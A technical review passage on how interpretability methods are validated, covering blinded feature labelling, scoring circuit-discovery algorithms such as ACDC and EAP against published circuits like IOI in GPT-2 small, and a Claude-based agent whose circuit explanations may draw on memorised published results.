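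### Blinding as researchers have practised it

Blinding means withholding information that could bias an annotator or a judge. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) applied an unusually strict form of it to their own method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder is a wide network trained to imitate an MLP layer while activating only a few of its own features on any given token. The researchers tried to work out what a feature responds to from the circuit that activates it, without reading the text on which it is active.

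They gave two reasons for not reading the text first. A researcher who has seen the text may look only for circuits that fit it, and so miss other things the feature does. The researcher may also ignore false explanations that a faulty method produces, and so overrate the method.

Dunefsky and colleagues chose nine features at random from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small. They could not look at the words in a passage until they had settled on a final guess about the feature, and until then they could refer to the passage only by its number in the dataset. They could compute which earlier features and heads contributed to the chosen feature on that passage. They could also use anything that came from the weights alone, including a list of the vocabulary tokens that most directly activate an early feature.

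One of the features was strongly active at token 37 of a passage. The early features contributing from that position responded to semicolons. The circuit also led to a feature for years one position earlier, features for surnames two positions earlier, and an opening bracket six positions earlier. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the passage, which contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

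| Guess made without the text | What the text showed | Researchers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| The single word "All" | The same | Success |
| Phrases like "said in an interview" | The same | Success |
| "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
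| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing things, in general | Mostly a success |
| Phrases like "with a total estimated…" | A local context feature | Failure |
| "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects of study in general | Failure |

The wrong guess about "with a total estimated…" had seemed well supported, because Dunefsky and colleagues had found features for the word "estimated" in all three passages they examined. Many of the passages that most strongly activated the feature under study did fit the guess, but those that activated it more weakly often looked quite different. Afterwards, they said they might have recognized it as a local context feature from the heavy involvement of attention heads. If they had read the text first, they could easily have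 noticed the attention heads, reached the right answer and credited the method with it.

The blinding in this study leaked information. The earliest features often respond to single tokens, so an analyst who sees which of them are active can reconstruct much of the passage. The researchers therefore added a restricted version in which they could not use that information. The appendix lists seven of the nine cases as restricted, although the main text counts six out of eight. Four of the five full successes were restricted, so the leak doesn't explain most of them.

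The scoring was less strict than the guessing. Dunefsky and colleagues do not describe a separate judge, so they seem to have compared their guesses with the text themselves. Their scores are also a bit uneven, since they counted "synonyms of 'to catch'", which is too broad, as mostly a success, but "biology", which is too narrow, as a failure. They may have had good reasons for this, but a scoring rule written down beforehand would have made it easier to check.

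These case studies tested the method on features nobody had studied, using the text as the answer. The same researchers also tested it against a published reference, the greater-than circuit. The method gave a high weight to features in MLP layer 10 that received information through head 9.1, and they said this corroborated the original analysis. They computed those weights, so there was less room for wishful reading than with a written label, but they knew before they started that the earlier researchers had singled out MLP layer 10.

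A milder form of blinding hides where a feature came from but shows the text. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 transcoder features with 50 SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M and rated how interpretable each one seemed before looking up its source. They found 41 transcoder features interpretable, eight possibly interpretable and one uninterpretable, compared with 38, eight and four for the SAE features. This procedure protects against annotators favouring their own invention, but an annotator who sees patterns that aren't there would still raise both sets of ratings.

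In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used a similar design to compare the SAE features of a one-layer transformer with its individual neurons. A blinded annotator, himself one of the researchers, scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons. The samples covered the whole range of activation, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can look consistent if the annotator sees only its strongest examples. The rubric covered his confidence in an explanation, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the text and the tokens the feature promotes. The median score was 12 for feature samples and 0 for neuron samples, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis. A gap this large may have weakened the blinding, because an annotator who repeatedly finds some items clear and others baffling can probably guess which are features and which are neurons.

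### A protocol for comparing labels with known heads

Physicists usually blind the data instead of relying on people to ignore what they know. In blind analysis, a computer alters the data so that the scientists don't learn their results until they have mostly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). According to MacCoun and Perlmutter, this is common in several subfields of physics (Inside Higher Ed). Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, a proposal for experimental psychology, points out that blinding needs at least two parties, one to blind the data and one to design the analysis. A head survey could divide the work in the same way.

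Before labelling began, a coordinator would fix the reference heads, the rule for a match and the number of features the annotator should read for each head. The annotator would then receive the features under random codes. The display used in the GPT-2 small survey would have to hide the head's number, the layer numbers, the heads' shares and the feature numbers, because anyone can look up those features in a public database. The annotator would label every head, rate their confidence in each label, and hand over the labels before learning what any of the codes stood for.

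Decoys would be mixed in with the previously studied heads. Unstudied heads could serve as decoys, but an annotator who calls one of them an induction head may be right. Heads from a model with scrambled weights are a cleaner test. Anthropic researchers trained an SAE on their one-layer transformer after shuffling the entries of each weight matrix, and they could interpret little of what it learned apart from features for single tokens. An annotator who finds induction heads in a model like that is applying the label too easily.

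Giving heads false names would directly test whether an annotator uses prior knowledge. The coordinator could show the annotator the features of head 3.0 under the name 5.5, after warning that some names would be wrong. If the annotator writes "induction", the label came from the name.

A second person who had not seen the features would judge the matches. This judge would receive pairs of an annotator's label and a published role, some of them deliberately wrong. If the judge accepts 85% of the true pairs and 5% of the wrong ones, the labels are specific. If the judge instead accepts 50% of the wrong ones, the labels are too vague for a match to mean much. Each wrong pair would have to combine a label and a published role from components with different roles, since swapping the labels of two induction heads would not make either pair wrong.

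Another way to expose vague labels is to test whether a model can use them to make predictions, since a label as loose as "tracks context" would be little help. In the 2023 study, a language model wrote an explanation of each feature. The researchers then gave a model only the explanation and asked whether the feature would make particular tokens more likely. Half of the tokens were the ones the feature promoted most and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The average accuracy was 74% for SAE features and 58% for neurons.

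Finally, the published results would include the misses, both the heads for which the annotator found no pattern and those given a clear label that didn't match.

All this takes more people and time than a survey by one person, and few people are suitable. Most people who could judge whether a label fits an S-inhibition head have read the IOI study. The blinding will also fail for some heads, because annotators will recognise them from their behaviour. An expert who sees features that predict a name from earlier in the text will think of heads 9.6 and 9.9, even when a code replaces the head's number. The coordinator could ask annotators to guess each head's identity after labelling it, and report the correctly guessed heads separately.

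A more basic objection is that people need to know what attention heads do to interpret them. Someone who has never heard of induction might describe the "board" feature in GELU-2L as "predicts 'board'" and miss that it depends on an earlier "blackboard", even though the method supplied the right evidence. An annotator's ignorance can therefore weaken the comparison too. In the illustration above, suppose that using a novice reduces a sound method's match rate from 90% to 30% and leaves the unsound method's at 10%. A match then multiplies the odds that the method is sound by 3 instead of 9.

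This is a good argument against recruiting annotators who know nothing, but it doesn't justify showing experts the head numbers. Experts can know what induction looks like without knowing which head they are looking at. They may still be too quick to see familiar roles, and the decoys would measure how often that happens. Blinding also doesn't have to prevent open-ended exploration. Kissane and colleagues had to know that 5.1 and 5.5 were both induction heads before they could ask how the two differed, but they could have asked this just as well after submitting blind labels.

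## Circuit-finding algorithms scored by overlap with published circuits

An algorithm that selects components by measuring their effects stores no information from earlier papers, which removes the most direct source of contamination. It also returns a list of components, which is easier to compare with a reference than a written label, but the comparison tests only localization.

The usual form of this check dates from 2023, when Conmy and colleagues tested the ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) algorithm on five known circuits.

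### How ACDC finds a circuit

ACDC selects which edges to keep. An edge carries one component's output into another, such as from S-inhibition head 8.6 to the queries of name mover 9.9. Every component feeds all the later ones through the residual stream, so GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately.

The researcher supplies prompts for the task, a matching set of corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ. The corrupted IOI prompts use three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer. ACDC then works backwards through the model:

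1. It runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores every component's output.
2. It takes the whole model as the candidate circuit and starts at the output.
3. It picks one edge into the current component and replaces what the edge carries with the stored value.
4. If this hardly changes the predictions, it removes the edge for good. Otherwise it puts the edge back.
5. After testing every edge into that component, it moves to the next one, until it reaches the input.

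"Hardly changes" has an exact meaning. If G is the full model, H is the candidate circuit and H′ is the candidate without the edge, ACDC removes the edge when

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

where D is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose the candidate's divergence from the full model is 0.30, and removing an edge raises it to 0.33. At τ = 0.0575 the edge goes, and at τ = 0.00398 it stays. Conmy and colleagues used both thresholds on IOI. Since ACDC never reconsiders a removed edge, the result can also depend on the order in which it tests them, and in one task it did.

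At the higher threshold, ACDC took eight minutes to find an IOI circuit with nine attention heads. All nine are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Nine heads drawn at random would include 1.6 of the 26 on average. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, and the earlier researchers had found all of them.

### Turning the comparison into a score

These two results each come from a single threshold. A strict threshold can produce a very clean list by leaving most of the circuit out, and the 68 greater-than edges are only about a quarter of the 262 in the reference. Conmy and colleagues therefore treated the task as a classification problem. Each edge in the model is either in the reference circuit or not, and the algorithm either returns it or doesn't. This gives two rates:

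true positive rate = reference edges returned / all reference edges

false positive rate = other edges returned / all other edges

The researchers ran ACDC with many thresholds and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under the resulting ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC, summarises the results across all thresholds. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation of reference edges from the rest, and ranking the edges at random gives about 0.5. They joined the points with the most pessimistic steps possible, so a method that yields only a few distinct circuits can fall below 0.5.

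An algorithm can have a high AUC even when many of the edges it returns are wrong, because reference edges are so rare. In the greater-than task, a false positive rate of 1% means 327 wrong edges. An algorithm that returned all 262 reference edges at that rate would have an almost perfect AUC, but more than half of the edges in its circuit would be wrong.

The other two methods were subnetwork probing (SP), which learns by gradient descent which components to keep, and head importance score for pruning (HISP), which estimates each component's importance from gradients and keeps the top k. The table lists the areas for the researchers' main setup, in which all three methods used corrupted prompts.

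| Reference circuit | Edges in reference | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 37 | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-than | 262 | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | 1,041 | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Fraction of "x" (planted) | 10 | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| List reversal (planted) | 15 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

ACDC did best on all three published circuits. Conmy and colleagues say in their main text that it also did best on list reversal, but HISP scored well above it in their own results. When they switched to replacing activations with zeros, ACDC recovered both planted circuits perfectly.

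The ranking depends on the settings. On IOI, replacing KL divergence with the logit difference lowers ACDC's area from 0.869 to 0.589 and raises HISP's to 0.836. The researchers tried both metrics, replacing activations with either corrupted activations or zeros, and HISP came first on IOI in three of the four combinations. They recommend KL divergence, partly because it recovered several circuits that others had found using different metrics. That's a sensible way to choose a setting, but the same circuits are no longer an independent test of it, because the people choosing it knew which circuits it should recover.

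Conmy and colleagues also warned that the published circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit more important ones, which limits what the scores can show. For example, ACDC agrees almost perfectly with the docstring reference circuit, but when they ran that 37-edge circuit by itself, its average logit difference was −1.6 (favoring a wrong answer), compared with 0.48 for the full model.

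### Newer algorithms on the same references

ACDC is now mostly a baseline. Its successors are usually faster, and their inventors still test them on IOI and greater-than.

Contextual decomposition (CD-T, 2024) splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen source and a part that doesn't, then uses fixed equations to carry both through the model. The source can be a single attention head, whose part is usually the difference between its output and the average. CD-T takes seconds, while ACDC often takes hours. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* reports an average area of 0.97 on IOI, greater-than and docstring, higher than ACDC and another baseline. This score isn't comparable to the 0.90 average of ACDC's three areas in the table above, because CD-T's score is for classifying attention heads and the table's are for classifying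 edges.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, criticise methods that test components one at a time. They published their method at a 2025 conference and posted it as a preprint in February 2026. It mixes noise into the output of every head at once:

new output = λ × original output + (1 − λ) × noise

IBCircuit gives each head its own λ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the λs together to preserve the model's predictions while letting through as little information as possible, and the heads with the highest λ form the circuit. The method needs no corrupted prompts. On IOI, its ROC curve was better than those of ACDC, SP and a gradient method. On greater-than, it was worse than ACDC's, perhaps because that task has many right answers instead of one.

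Bian and colleagues tested circuits with 10% of the heads, 20%, and so on. The smallest has about 14 heads, while the greater-than reference circuit has only eight, so their curves can't show whether a method would rank those eight first.

In *S³martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2027) try to find a circuit and assign roles to its components at the same time. (The preprint is from September 2026 but carries a 2027 conference date.) For each component, their method learns three weights that represent how likely it is to be unimportant, to pass information along, or to transform it. Individual MLP neurons also count as components, which gives GPT-2 small about 37,000 candidates instead of 144. They measured the share of the IOI circuit that each method recovered when limited to 50, 100, 150 or 200 components. S³martCirc recovered more than most other methods, and only simple activation patching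 did about as well.

Even the smallest of these circuits has room for all 26 heads, so imperfect recovery reflects a failure to rank them highly enough. Zheng and colleagues instead say that perfect recovery is impossible because there are so many components to choose from. They also report how the recovered share of the IOI circuit varied with two of the method's settings. If they used those results to choose the settings for their main comparison, they tuned the method partly against the reference circuit, as happened with ACDC.

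### One comparison, worked through

These papers differ in their candidates, references and thresholds, and each presents a new method that does well in its own tests. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their software library, CircuitKIT, runs other people's algorithms through one interface. They tried six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared the 15 top-scoring components from each with a reference list of 15 heads.

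Three of the six algorithms belong to the edge attribution patching (EAP) family. EAP estimates every edge's effect at once instead of patching edges one at a time. It multiplies the difference between the normal and corrupted activations by the gradient of the task metric. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two activations, and EAP-GP chooses those points adaptively.

| Algorithm | Matches out of 15 | Recall | Jaccard overlap |
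|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 10 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| EAP | 9 | 0.600 | 0.429 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 0.600 | 0.429 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.133 | 0.071 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Recall is the share of the reference that an algorithm finds. For EAP, it is 9/15 = 0.600. Jaccard overlap divides the number of matches by the number of distinct components across both lists. EAP matches nine reference heads, misses six, and picks six components that aren't in the reference, so its Jaccard overlap is 9/21 = 0.429. Because both lists have 15 entries, Jaccard overlap always ranks the algorithms in the same order as recall and adds no information.

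The algorithms could choose from 156 components (144 heads and 12 MLP layers), so 15 components drawn at random would include 15 × 15/156 = 1.44 of the reference heads on average. A random draw would get nine or more matches less than once in a million tries, and five or more about 0.7% of the time. It would get two or more 44% of the time, so ACDC's two matches here are no better than chance.

The nine IOI heads that this same algorithm found in 2023 were all correct. Seth and colleagues blame the scoring procedure, because ACDC produces a set of edges whose size varies, and they had to convert it into a fixed number of components. The conversion selected a whole row of heads in layer 10.

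CD-T had an average area of 0.97 in its inventors' tests but no matches in this comparison. Twelve of its 15 choices were MLP layers, which could not match because the reference contains only heads. Three heads drawn at random would all miss the reference 72% of the time, so the lack of matches is very weak evidence about how well CD-T ranks heads. Its circuit also did well when Seth and colleagues tested whether it reproduced the model's behaviour.

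IBCircuit's results vary almost as much. It outperformed competing methods on IOI in the paper that introduced it, but here it found only a third of the reference circuit. When Zheng and colleagues ran it on GPT-2, the components it selected did not form a connected circuit.

Seth and colleagues used one random seed for this test and say they don't mean it as a general ranking. The test is decent evidence that the EAP methods can find many of the published IOI heads, but the scores for CD-T and ACDC changed too much between papers for it to show that those methods can't find them.

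### What an overlap score hides

None of these scores measures whether anyone has understood the components. In the docstring circuit, head 1.4 does different jobs at two positions in the text. Conmy and colleagues did not separate positions when they ran ACDC on this circuit, so ACDC could recover the head but could not show that it has two jobs.

Zheng and colleagues do compare roles, using the acronym circuit. S³martCirc recovered four of the circuit's eight heads and labelled each as passing information along or transforming it, depending on how much the head changes the similarities between tokens. The labels for 1.0 (a previous token head, "passing along") and 11.4 (a letter mover, "transforming") fit the published roles. The other two heads, 8.11 and 10.10, got different labels, but the researchers note that earlier work had found that each does both. Either label would have been acceptable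 for these two, so only two of the four labels could have been wrong, and guessing would get both of those right a quarter of the time.

The two categories are also loose. Zheng and colleagues count IOI's name movers as transforming information, but Wang and colleagues describe them as copying names, which sounds more like passing information along.

A second problem is that an algorithm is penalized for finding a real component that the reference omits. ACDC's docstring circuit had six heads, five of which were on the original list of eight. That gives a precision (the share of its choices that are correct) of 5/6 and a recall of 5/8. The sixth head, 1.0, counted as an error, although the researchers who discovered the circuit later added it because it improved performance. Two of the three heads ACDC missed, 0.2 and 0.4, turned out not to matter on these prompts. With the reference corrected,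 all six of ACDC's heads are right, and it misses one of seven.

Something similar may have happened in the CircuitKIT test. Each EAP method included the first MLP layer among its 15 choices, which counts as an error because the reference has no MLP layers. But Wang and colleagues found that ablating this layer reverses the sign of the logit difference.

The score also depends on how someone translates a published circuit into a list of edges. Wang and colleagues grouped the IOI heads into classes and described how the classes connect. Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next, so the four S-inhibition heads and three name movers alone contribute 12 edges through the queries. They also added all the connections between these heads and the MLP layers, which the original account had left out, for a total of 1,041 edges. If some of those edges do nothing,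 an algorithm that correctly leaves them out gets a lower score.

Conmy and colleagues had to make a similar choice for the greater-than circuit. The published version includes every connection from earlier components to the queries of its middle-layer heads. These connections would have made up more than half of the reference circuit's edges, so they kept only the ones from early MLP layers. If they had kept them all, ACDC's 68 edges would have been an even smaller share of the reference circuit.

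Counting heads avoids some of these decisions but not all of them. The IOI circuit has 26 heads in the original paper, 18 in the version Haklay and colleagues use and 15 in CircuitKIT. An algorithm that returned exactly the 18 would have a recall of 100% against that version and 69% against the original. In the CircuitKIT run, ACDC matched two of the 15 heads, a recall of 13%. Layer 10 contains six of the original 26 heads (10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.7 and 10.10), so if ACDC really selected the entire layer, its recall against the original list would be at least 23%, even though selecting a whole layer is little evidence that an algorithm can pick out the right heads.

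### Why algorithms miss the negative heads

The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, are part of the published IOI circuit but make the right answer less likely. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did not recover them at any threshold when it used the logit difference as its metric.

This follows from the rule for removing edges. With the logit difference, ACDC removes an edge if doing so lowers the score by less than τ. Suppose the candidate circuit has a logit difference of 3.0, and cutting off head 10.7 raises it to 3.4. The loss is −0.4, which is below any positive threshold, so ACDC always removes the edge. A rule like this keeps the parts that help with the task, but can remove other parts that the model uses.

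KL divergence should be fairer, since it penalises any departure from the full model's predictions, including an improvement. ACDC recovered the negative heads with this metric, but only at very small thresholds. At τ = 0.00398, its circuit had 443 edges and included many heads that aren't in the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues leave open why the threshold has to be so low.

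HISP ranks each component by the absolute size of its estimated effect, so a harmful head can score as highly as a helpful one. This might partly explain why HISP did so much better than ACDC on IOI with the logit difference, although nobody tested it. CD-T's inventors likewise attribute its high scores to how well it recovers negative and supporting heads. S³martCirc probably has the opposite bias, because part of its training objective rewards a circuit for giving the right answer, which negative heads make less likely.

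The reference list can also hide the problem. Seth and colleagues built their 15-head list from six classes of IOI heads and left out the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. An algorithm that selects those two heads gets no credit for them and has only 13 choices left to match the heads on the list.

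## Language-model agents that repeat published circuit analyses

Circuit-finding algorithms leave a person to interpret the components. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues gave that task to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They had it interpret the components of six circuits that other researchers had already explained, then compared its explanations with the published ones.

A model's training data can contaminate its interpretations, but researchers can at least use a separate session to test what the model can recall, without affecting the analysis. Asking Krzyzanowski which heads he knew, however, would have reminded him of them.

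### How the agent studies a component

The agent works on one component at a time. Its instructions name the component (such as layer 9, head 9), list 20 prompts for the task, and give the token position to look at. They also include some measurements on ten of the prompts, so the agent has evidence before it runs anything. It then repeats three steps:

1. It analyses the latest results.
2. It writes down several hypotheses that could explain them, usually three to five.
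3. It requests new experiments and gives the purpose of each. A separate program runs them and returns the results.

The loop ends when the agent states a final hypothesis instead of requesting more experiments.

The agent has four tools. One shows where a head attends from a given position. Another, the logit lens, passes a component's output straight to the model's final step to show which tokens the model would predict from it. The third does activation patching between two prompts. The agent can write these prompts itself, and its instructions require it to use this tool. The fourth lists a prompt's tokens with their positions, so that the agent can use the other three at the right positions.

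Haklay and colleagues show part of an agent's run on head 9.9, a name mover in the IOI circuit. In a prompt where Gregory was the giver, the head put 0.81 of its attention from the final "to" on "Joseph". The logit lens strongly predicted whichever name the head attended to. The agent proposed five hypotheses, including a general rule for finding "the other person" and a simple rule based on word position. It then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names, added a third person and patched the head's output.

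The agent concluded that head 9.9 identifies the human recipient of an action and makes that name more likely. Patching the head lowered the correct name's probability by 0.08 to 0.16. This conclusion is close to the published role, but some details are doubtful. The agent described the head as specialised for human names, but García-Carrasco and colleagues found the same head copying capital letters in acronyms. It also described the head as carrying positional information and not the identity of a name, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' evidence that the head copies names.

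After the agent has described every component, Claude groups the components by function, separately for each token position. It uses only the written descriptions and the evidence they cite.

### Six circuits and three scores

The six circuits differ a lot in how hard their component labels are to guess. The last column of the table shows how many components are in the largest published group. An annotator who gave every component that group's label, without looking at the model, would get that many right.

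| Task | Model | Components | Published groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 4 (22%) |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 4 (29%) |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 8 (67%) |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 4 (50%) |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 | 11 (41%) |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 40 (63%) |

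Greater-than is even easier than you would expect from its 67%. One of its two groups contains all the attention heads and the other all the MLP layers. The agent's instructions specify which kind of component it is studying, so it could sort all 12 components correctly without running an experiment.

OpenAI's GPT-5 acts as the judge. It reads one of the agent's explanations and matches it with one of the published descriptions for that circuit. Haklay and colleagues compute three scores:

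- Component functionality accuracy is the share of individual explanations that the judge matches with the right published group.
- Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the agent's groups. The judge matches each group's description with a published one, and the score for that group is the share of its members that belong there. The final score is the average over the agent's groups.
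- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions and compares only the groupings. It pairs each of the agent's groups with at most one published group, choosing the pairs that put as many components as possible in the right place.

The last two can give quite different results. Consider the nine IOI heads that act at the final "to". The published groups are four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10). Suppose the agent instead forms these groups:

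| Agent's group | Members | Judge's match | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7, 11.10 | Name movers | 3/5 |
| B | 7.3, 7.9 | S-inhibition | 2/2 |
| C | 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition | 2/2 |

Cluster functionality accuracy is the average of 0.6, 1 and 1, or 0.87. For component assignment accuracy, the best pairing matches group A with the name movers (three heads in common) and group B with the S-inhibition heads (two in common). This leaves group C paired with the negative name movers, none of which it contains. Five of the nine heads are correctly assigned, so the score is 0.56.

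In this example, the agent failed to notice that heads 10.7 and 11.10 push against the right answer, which is a real error about what they do. It also split the S-inhibition heads into two pairs. This may not be an error, since the pairs could differ in some way the original researchers didn't report. Even so, the split lowers the component assignment accuracy score, though no other score.

All three scores assume that each component belongs to one group. In the entity-tracking circuit, head 11.23 is in three of the four published groups and head 12.23 is in two, so neither head has a single correct group.

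### The agent did about as well as a single pass

Haklay and colleagues analysed every component three times and repeated the grouping five times for each analysis. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

They compared it with a simpler "one-shot" system, which also used Claude Opus 4.1. This system ran a fixed set of experiments on ten of the prompts, gave Claude all the results at once and asked for an explanation. Claude could not request anything more. For patching, the system picked the second prompts at random from the task's dataset, whereas the agent could write prompts to test a particular idea.

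Both systems came fairly close to the published explanations, but neither matched them consistently. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system. Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the published labels. For example, a head in Pythia-160M labeled "previous token" often attends to other tokens.

The scores can't show whether the agent's extra experiments were useful, because the judge only has to choose among two to seven descriptions. Once an explanation is clear enough for the judge to pick "name mover", making it more accurate doesn't raise the score. The agent's tests with other verbs and with three people might have uncovered a fact about head 9.9 that the published account leaves out, but the score would have been the same.

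The agent's doubtful claim that head 9.9 carries no information about a name's identity can also go unpenalized, because the agent's explanation still resembles the name mover description more than the other five.

Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to revise its hypotheses a key advantage over the one-shot system. In their examples, the agent designs sensible experiments, such as replacing the two people with a company and a client to see whether the head still works. But they selected these examples and did not score the quality of the experiments across all the runs. The agent may well do better research than the one-shot system, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

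The two systems may instead have scored similarly because both use the same model, Claude. If Claude already knew the answers, neither system needed good experiments to find them.

### What the models could recite

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit from memory in as much detail as it could, including each head's number and role. They gave it the circuit's name and one example sentence, and it could not run experiments or search the web. They also put the same question to GPT-5, which served as the judge.

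| Class | Published heads | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2.2, 4.11 | 0.1, 0.10 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0.1, 0.10, 1.4, 2.2, 3.0 | None |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.8, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.6, 7.9 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.6, 9.9 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | None | 10.7 |
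| Backup name mover | Eight heads, including 10.10 | None | 10.10 |

Claude named 17 different heads, and 16 of them are in the 18-head version of the circuit that the agent had to explain. Seventeen heads drawn at random from the model's 144 would include about two from the circuit. Claude put all 16 in the right class, but it also listed one of them, the previous token head 2.2, as a duplicate token head. Its only other mistake about the heads was to list 1.4, which isn't in the circuit, as a duplicate token head. The printed answer breaks off after the induction heads, so Claude may have gone on to name the negative name movers too.

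Claude's account of the mechanism was less reliable. In its notes before the answer, it wrote that the model should predict the repeated name. The model should predict the other name, as Claude correctly wrote in the answer itself. Claude also wrote in the notes that previous token heads attend from the final position, but they act just after the first "John".

GPT-5 recalled less of the circuit. It named ten heads, nine of them among the original 26, and put seven in the right class. Some of its explanations were wrong even for heads it classified correctly. It described head 10.7 as making the repeated name less likely, but in the published account the head makes "Mary" less likely. It also gave the wrong title for the original paper.

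The agent's summary for head 9.9 begins with the head's layer and number. If the judge sees these and remembers the head's published role, it could match even a poor explanation with "name mover". Removing the layer and number before judging would prevent this. The program that runs the experiments could also hide them from the agent by using made-up names, but the agent could still recognise the task from its prompts.

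### Why the recall was easy to miss

The agent's knowledge was not obvious from its work. Claude did not mention during the analysis that it recognised the IOI task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. The one-shot system did use one of them, describing head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern.

Both systems made mistakes on IOI, which surprised Haklay and colleagues most because Claude could effectively recall the answers. A score below 100% also does not prove that a system worked the answers out. A model can recall a fact when asked directly and still not use it in a long analysis of one head, and the judge can mark a correct explanation wrong.

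Asking a model directly about a published circuit is a useful check, but it only shows what the model can recall, not whether that recall influenced its explanations. Mistakes in what it recalls could help settle this. For example, Claude wrongly recalled head 2.2 as a duplicate token head. If the agent gave 2.2 the same label after seeing that it attends to the previous token, the label probably came from memory.

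The agent also can't detect some published roles with its tools. Like Krzyzanowski, it can't see how an S-inhibition head changes what later heads attend to. If it still said that head 8.6 redirects the name movers' attention, it would be either remembering the published account or guessing.

### Adding noise to the evidence

Haklay and colleagues also tested whether Claude was using its experiments at all. They ran both systems on the IOI task again, but corrupted the results that came back from the tools:

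result shown = (1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result

The shuffled result has the same numbers in a random order. For an attention pattern, this moves the attention weights to the wrong tokens. When α is 0, the system receives the true results, and when α is 1, it receives only shuffled ones. If Claude were just reciting the published answers, raising α should make little difference.

They tested α at 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, and 1, with three random seeds. Both systems' accuracy hardly changed up to 0.7 but got much worse above that. Memory alone therefore can't explain how well the systems did with clean results, because a system that ignored the evidence would have kept its score even when α was 1.

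The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. At α = 0.7, the shuffled numbers have more than twice the weight of the true ones, yet both systems still did almost as well as with clean data. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have worked out the answer from what survived of the true pattern.

An example shows how the second explanation could be right. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.80 of its attention and four other tokens 0.05 each, and in one prompt the shuffle moves the 0.80 to "store". If each prompt is shuffled separately, the false peak falls on different tokens and mostly averages out over many prompts.

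| α | "Mary", one prompt | "store", same prompt | "Mary", average over many prompts | Each other token, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At α = 0.7, someone who looked at only one prompt would be misled, but comparing many prompts would still show that "Mary" gets more than twice as much attention as any other token. By 0.9 the difference is small enough to miss, and at 1 it is gone. An annotator with no memory of the circuit could therefore also produce a curve that is flat at first and then falls steeply.

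Claude may see through the shuffled logit lens results even more easily. Shuffling probabilities over the whole vocabulary would usually give the highest probability to a random word that makes no sense after "gave a drink to". The right name would come second, and Claude could ignore the random word.

Running the same test on a circuit that Claude can't recite would help distinguish the two explanations. If the curve were just as flat, memory wouldn't be needed to explain it. Haklay and colleagues ran the test only on IOI, the only circuit they had confirmed Claude remembers.

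The steep fall in accuracy with shuffled results is also hard to interpret, because shuffled results are misleading, not just uninformative. An agent that knows the published answer but has been told to rely on its experiments may abandon that answer when bad data contradict it. The fall shows that the evidence influences what Claude writes, but Claude could still be relying on memory when the evidence agrees with what it remembers.

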